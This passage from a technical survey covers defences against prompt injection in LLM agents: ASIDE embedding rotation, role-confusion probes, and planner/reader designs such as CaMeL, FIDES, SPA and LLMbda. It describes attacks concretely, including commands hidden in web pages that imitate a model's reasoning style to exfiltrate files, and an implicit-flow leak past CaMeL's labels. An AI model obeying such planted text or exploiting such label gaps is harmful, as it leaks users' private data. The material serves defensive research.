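For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation adds no trainable weights and preserves vector lengths and the angles between vectors, so the relations among data words stay the same. The surrounding software assigns the roles by source, so a fake end-of-data marker in an email cannot turn its text into an instruction.

The model still has to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion weights on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks included. To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models trained with special tokens and a written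 explanation of the roles. The models remained about as useful on ordinary tasks.

The next table gives average success rates for attacks hidden in the data. BIPIA and StruQ are standard collections of such attacks.

| Test | Special tokens and explanation | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

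The averages include some failures. For Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate on the last test rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. When the users themselves were the attackers, ASIDE lowered the success rate by about nine points on two tests and made little or no difference on two others. All of these attacks came from existing collections, and the earlier experiments with trained attackers showed how much such collections can understate a model's vulnerability.

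The rotation itself accounts for at least part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an inserted instruction ordinary vectors instead of rotated ones, the model carried it out almost twice as often. They also found a direction in the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B that indicates an instruction. In instructions inserted into data, this direction was active on 39% of tokens without ASIDE and 15% with it, so the model still represented some marked text as instructions.

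### Role confusion

Models can also fail when every label is correct. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied the tags that chat models use for five roles: system prompt, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and the output of tools such as a web browser. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal vectors. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only how the tags changed those vectors.

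They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening in GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier gave passages of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% for the reasoning role with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers put user tags around the entire conversation, the average was again 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role. Text that sounded like reasoning had the same internal signature as text tagged as reasoning, and the wrong tag barely changed it.

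The effect also appeared in three other open models and in another pair of roles. When text written by real users was placed inside tool tags, the probability assigned to the user role was still 76% to 88%, and the probability assigned to the tool role was never more than 20%. An agent faces this situation when it reads a web page containing a command written in a user's style.

Attackers can exploit the confusion by imitating a trusted role. Ye and colleagues tried to make agents upload a private file by hiding a command in a web page. The command alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except on one model, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding text in the style of the target model's own reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful requests from users, rewriting the imitated reasoning in a different style while keeping the same argument cut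 the success rate from 61% to 10%.

The classifier's scores also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 further attempts to steal a file, the researchers varied how the surrounding text introduced the same command. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command looked least like user text inside the model, and 70% of the time when it looked most like user text. The score is available before the model writes its first token, so a developer might be able to use it as a warning.

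The rewriting experiment is strong evidence that style affects obedience, although a rewrite can change more than style. The link between the internal scores and success is less direct evidence of causation. The classifier covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion weights.

These findings concern tags placed around a passage. ASIDE instead marks every token, which might be harder to override. Zverev and colleagues trained a similar classifier and found that it could distinguish instructions from data at every layer of an ASIDE model. But Ye and colleagues' classifier also worked on ordinary tags until the style of the text conflicted with them. Running the imitation attacks against an ASIDE model would be a more informative test.

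### Marking compared with blocking

Rotating a vector removes no information, because reversing the rotation recovers the original exactly. A web page marked this way can therefore in principle affect the answer as much as an unmarked one. Whether the model ignores a command in marked text depends on its weights, and only measurements support the claim that it will. Blocking the page with a correct attention mask makes the answer independent of the page for any weights, though the error in Contextual Integrity Verification shows why the direction the mask blocks needs checking.

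| | Marking | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| What the design guarantees | Each token carries the label that the software gave it | Blocked text cannot affect the protected output |
| What depends on the weights | Whether the model disregards commands in the text | How well the model performs without the text |
| Can the model summarise the text? | Yes | No |
| What an incorrect source label causes | The model may obey a stranger's text | A stranger's text may reach the protected output |

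A system can use both methods on the same page, blocking it from outputs that don't need it and marking it for those that do. For the invoice in the earlier bank example, a designer can also narrow the channel to a sum below €10,000, to the nearest cent. That leaves a million possible values, or about 20 bits, which is little more than one token can carry. The channel is then too narrow for a paragraph of hidden instructions, though it can still pass a wrong amount.

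## Programs that control the flow around an unrestricted model

Many companies build agents on hosted models whose architecture they can neither see nor change. They can still decide what text each call to the model receives and what their own software does with the reply. Leaving a web page out of a prompt works like a perfect attention mask. If nothing else in the prompt came from the page, the page cannot influence the reply, whatever the model's weights are. Several recent systems rely on this. They are designed for the case where an attacker controls everything a model writes after it reads the attacker's text, and they enforce the security rules in ordinary code. Training has not removed the need for such code. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

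### An email assistant in three parts

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. An ordinary agent keeps the request and the emails in one conversation, so the model that chooses the next action also receives the hidden instruction.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner reads the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the emails. A reader sees the emails but has no tools. Ordinary code carries the data between them:

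1. The planner asks for the emails. The code fetches them, stores them in a variable and tells the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of that variable. The code passes the emails to the reader and stores the reply in a second variable.
3. The planner asks the code to send the second variable to the colleague.

The hidden instruction can change the content of the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or add a tool call, because the planner chose the recipient and the tool calls without the instruction in its input.

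The code also labels each variable with how far its sources can be trusted and who may read it. It checks these labels before every action, following the integrity and secrecy rules from the first section. For example, if Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, the code will send text based on both files only to Ben and Carla.

Some tasks don't fit this division. If the user asks the assistant to complete today's items on a to-do list, the planner cannot choose any actions until the list has been read.

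### CaMeL and FIDES

Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and others presented CaMeL in 2025. Its planner writes a Python program for the whole task. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and applies a policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on every policy being written correctly. CaMeL also has no proof that its interpreter tracks information correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it does not. For example, inserting an untrusted value into text made the interpreter treat the result as trusted.

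*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that plans one step at a time. FIDES shows a tool's result to the planner if the result's label is no more restrictive than the conversation's, and otherwise hides it in a variable. The planner can also query the reader model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may allow such an answer in an action where it would forbid free text, because a stranger's email can contribute only one bit through a yes-or-no answer.

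Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which requires that any sequence of tool calls the agent makes produce the same public results on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets. The property does not cover implicit flows through the choice of calls. An agent can satisfy it and still send a colleague "hello" only if the user's bank balance exceeds €10,000. The researchers considered full non-interference too strict because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after a call to a tool that might have read a secret. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic.

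AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while some of the data they read contains attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack, although Garby and colleagues note that the evaluation excluded two injections as outside the policies' scope. With the policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a single-conversation agent under the same checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the single-conversation agent, which was then undefended. Splitting the work therefore reduces task completion only slightly, but without the checks every design let some attacks through.

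An agent can also ask the user for approval when a check fails. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked labels, including FIDES, needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than an agent without labels, while completing as many tasks.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

SPA (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) requires a complete plan before any tool runs. A plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, question the reader, show something to the user, branch, or repeat. The plan language has no arithmetic or free-form code, so a checker can trace every dependency in advance.

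Each new value gets the strictest secrecy label and the lowest trust label among its inputs. Steps inside a branch also take on the label of the branch's condition. If any step breaks a tool's policy, SPA rejects the whole plan and does not let the planner try again. Because the check finishes before any tool runs, a rejection cannot reveal what the tools would have returned.

SPA also protects information that an agent keeps for later. Suppose the agent stores an invoice on Monday and the user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. Tuesday's planner sees a description that Monday's planner wrote, but not the invoice. If the new plan retrieves the invoice, the invoice keeps its original label, so an account number that an attacker planted on Monday still counts as untrusted.

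Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, in 949 further runs under attack, and on a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests. All runs used GPT-5.4-nano.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
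| Several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The version without label checks still has some defense, because its planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any new untrusted data. On the original tasks, adding the labels therefore stopped only four more attacks, all on one banking task, and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. About 53% of runs ended when a plan failed the label check, typically because it used a tool's untrusted output in an action that required trusted data. In the version with several requests, two of the recorded successes were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan, so the benchmark probably miscounted them.

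These attacks were a weak test of the labels because most of them tried to give the agent new instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Girrens and Wang call for tests of attacks that don't need to alter the plan, such as changing only the account number on an invoice.

### Influence through control flow

CaMeL tries to track implicit flows, but Garby and colleagues found one that it misses. In a simplified version, the variables "rich" and "tmp" both start as true and public, and the program runs three lines.

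| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| if balance > threshold: tmp = False | tmp becomes false and secret | nothing happens |
| if tmp: rich = False | nothing happens | rich becomes false and stays public |
| if rich: send email | email goes out | no email |

The email reveals whether the balance is above the threshold, even though "rich" is labeled public in both runs. CaMeL raises a variable's label when it runs an assignment under a secret condition. When the balance is high, CaMeL skips the assignment to "rich", so its label stays public. SPA prevents this leak by checking both branches and discarding any variable created inside a branch when that branch ends.

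Garby and colleagues propose the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. It has operations for sending a prompt, copying or clearing a conversation, and running code that a model wrote. Every value has a label. If a program acting on a secret condition tries to add a message to a public conversation, the run stops.

The stop can itself reveal something, so the main theorem allows for it. Take two starting points that look the same to an observer, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees result q in each case. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs stop early or never end. The theorem states that some ω exists with

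μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

Suppose one starting point gives "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with 0.3, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.4. The theorem allows this pair because ω can be 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", which add up to 1. It rules out 0.4 and 0.5 for the second starting point, because ω would need to be at least 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. If every run finishes, the two distributions must be identical. In general, they can differ by no more than the average probability of not finishing.

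The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during the run, and assumes nothing about the model's weights. It is therefore a structural guarantee about the program around the model. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean, in the same project as the interpreter that calls the model. Retries happen inside the language, so an attacker can't exploit an untracked retry loop, as one could in CaMeL. The theorem assumes that a reply depends only on the conversation sent to the model and on chance. A server that let one customer's request change another's answer would break this assumption. The developer must also label the data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

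### Endorsing untrusted data

Strict rules block some legitimate requests, such as paying a bill according to a file from an outside source. LLMbda therefore lets a program deliberately relabel untrusted data as trusted, an operation called endorsement. The endorsed data passes the tools' checks, but the theorem no longer guarantees that an attacker didn't choose it. A second theorem shows that secrets still cannot influence public results, except by stopping a run, regardless of how an attacker chooses the untrusted data or what the program endorses.

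A careful program endorses only values from a short list. If it sorts emails into eight categories and endorses the category, an attacker's email can affect only which of the eight is chosen, or three bits of information. But the language doesn't require planners to limit endorsement this way, and a planner that endorsed a whole file would let through anything an attacker could write in it.

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each run three times. The table gives the share completed with no attacks present.

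| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | not tested | 37.5% |
| LLMbda agent, with endorsement | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| LLMbda agent, without endorsement | not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |

With so few tasks, each figure is uncertain by about 20 percentage points, but the drop when CaMeL's checks are on is still large. Garby and colleagues found a similar drop with the system from *Language-Based Agent Control*. Their agent completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them.

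Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against the LLMbda agent with endorsement, and none succeeded against the agent without it. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels could have prevented this only by blocking the task.

The low attack rate is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, a normal plan for the task never calls the tools that the attack needs, so planning in advance is usually enough to stop the attack. With CaMeL's checks off, however, two of these attacks still succeeded because the planner had written a loop that carried out whatever tool instructions it found in a file.

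### When everything a model writes counts as untrusted

Most of these systems treat everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. This rule is safe because information in an ordinary transformer can flow from every earlier token to every later one. But it also labels output that the text did not affect, and this over-labelling spreads to whatever later steps make from that output.

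Over-labelling explains only some of the blocked tasks. An agent that pays an invoice really does depend on the invoice, and more precise labels would not change that. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined programs that insert data into prompts, taken from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories. They found that only 12% to 14% of the inserted pieces had no visible effect on the output. Over-labelling in a single call is therefore fairly small, though it can build up over a long task.

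Costa and colleagues mention one remedy but do not use it. The system would find the messages that influenced a reply and generate the reply again from those alone, so that the new reply can have a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. Making these estimates requires measuring influence inside the model.

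### Geometric Information Flow

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure, Geometric Information Flow, in *GIF*. They add small random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens in one passage of a prompt, and ask how much the model's next token reveals about the noise. This quantity is the mutual information I(U; Y), where U is the noise and Y is the next token. It is the reduction in uncertainty about U that comes from seeing Y.

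Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they bound it using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Let J be the Jacobian from the passage's vectors to the model's final vector, W the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible token, and p the resulting probabilities. Then

M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

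where τ is the variance of the noise, I the identity matrix and det the determinant. F measures how strongly a change in the scores changes the probabilities. The theorem is

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof assumes that the model is smooth near the actual prompt, so that J predicts the effect of a small change with an error at most proportional to the square of the change's size. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, which verifies the mathematics under that assumption but does not certify any particular model or the software that computes the score.

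In practice, the software estimates M's effect with random probes. Even with the most probes tested, its estimates differed from the exact scores by about 36%. The ranking of tokens was much more reliable, as about 92% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were the same under the estimated and exact scores. The experiments therefore used the ranking and not the bound.

In the main test, the researchers counted how many of the tokens that most influenced an agent's action belonged to a known attack or to known private data. The table gives the chance, averaged over six models, that a run with a real violation got a higher count than a run without one. Guessing would give 50%. RTBAS is an earlier method based on attention weights.

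| Benchmark | GIF, top 5 tokens | GIF, top 50 tokens | RTBAS, top 5 tokens | RTBAS, top 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks) | 75% | 91% | 56% | 84% |
| MSB (attacks) | 84% | 92% | 53% | 76% |
| AgentDAM (private data) | 64% | 75% | 54% | 57% |

A deployed system would not know in advance which tokens belong to an attack, so Štorek and colleagues also gave the most influential passages to a language model, which decided whether to allow the action. It judged about as well as it did with the full record of the run, or better. With only the most influential passage, it used 27% to 37% as many tokens as with the full record on the two attack benchmarks. The results barely changed when the scores were computed on a model with 0.6 billion weights instead of the agent's own model, even when the agent's model was 200 times larger. Developers could therefore use the method with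 closed models, but any bound would then apply to the small model and not to the one that acts.

### Why a local bound is weaker than non-interference

A local bound covers only tiny changes to the vectors of the existing forbidden text, but an attacker can replace every word. Non-interference covers such replacements because it must hold for any two versions of the text.

Xu and colleagues prove that the local score can be almost zero even when the text decides the answer. In their example, a single number u represents the text, and the model chooses between two tokens with scores 20u and 0. At u = 1 it picks the first token with near certainty, so small changes to u hardly matter and M is about 0.0000008. At u = −1 it picks the other token. With noise of variance 1, the formula estimates the mutual information at less than a millionth of a bit. The true value is more than half a bit, because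 noise of that size makes u negative about one time in six, which flips the output. The example is consistent with the theorem, which holds only as the noise shrinks to zero.

The weakness matters most for short, confident decisions such as "approve" or "reject", because F approaches zero as one token's probability approaches 1. For one in five outputs of the open model Qwen3-8B, one token had a probability above 99%.

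Sightline, Xu and colleagues' alternative, measures the attention from the output to each piece of the prompt and learns from labelled examples which pieces the model used. They set its threshold so that it should miss at most 1% of true influences on average. On new programs, it missed about 1% and removed 44% to 66% of the false influences. In an agent, it removed about half of the over-labelling and let no attack through. However, its guarantee holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and attackers have a strong incentive to write text that breaks this condition.

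### Checking the program instead of the model

A program around a model is in some ways easier for an outsider to check than a limit inside one. It is ordinary software, often short, and can run on the customer's own computer while the model stays with its provider. The provider does not have to disclose weights, attention masks or serving code, and the guarantee still holds if the model is replaced. A mask inside the model can be more precise, because it can keep a web page from influencing one token of a reply while letting it influence another. An outside program needs separate calls to do this.

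The trusted base also differs. Both designs need correct source labels, but an agent also depends on the policy for each tool and the software that enforces those policies.

Some systems also leave part of the decision to a model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to clean up a shared page that mixed real and invented private records. An agent's refusals to delete entries showed which ones were real, even though it had written nothing secret. Their defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every attempt to write or share, and a separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records. Leakage was between 0% and 3.3% across their tests, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best existing defence. Ordinary code ensures that the comparison always takes place, but the evidence that the comparison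 is accurate comes only from tests.

Even a perfect check gives little assurance about actions that the policy permits. In the Slack example, a policy may require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message, because otherwise the assistant could never forward a summary. A malicious email can then make the summary false, or add a link that the colleague will click because it seems to come from the user. The planner can also make mistakes without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that a model may misread a request and call a tool it didn't need, even when all its data is trusted. If the user asks to message Anna Smith and the planner picks the wrong Anna from a trusted address book, the labels are still correct, and the message is sent as long as that Anna is allowed to read it.
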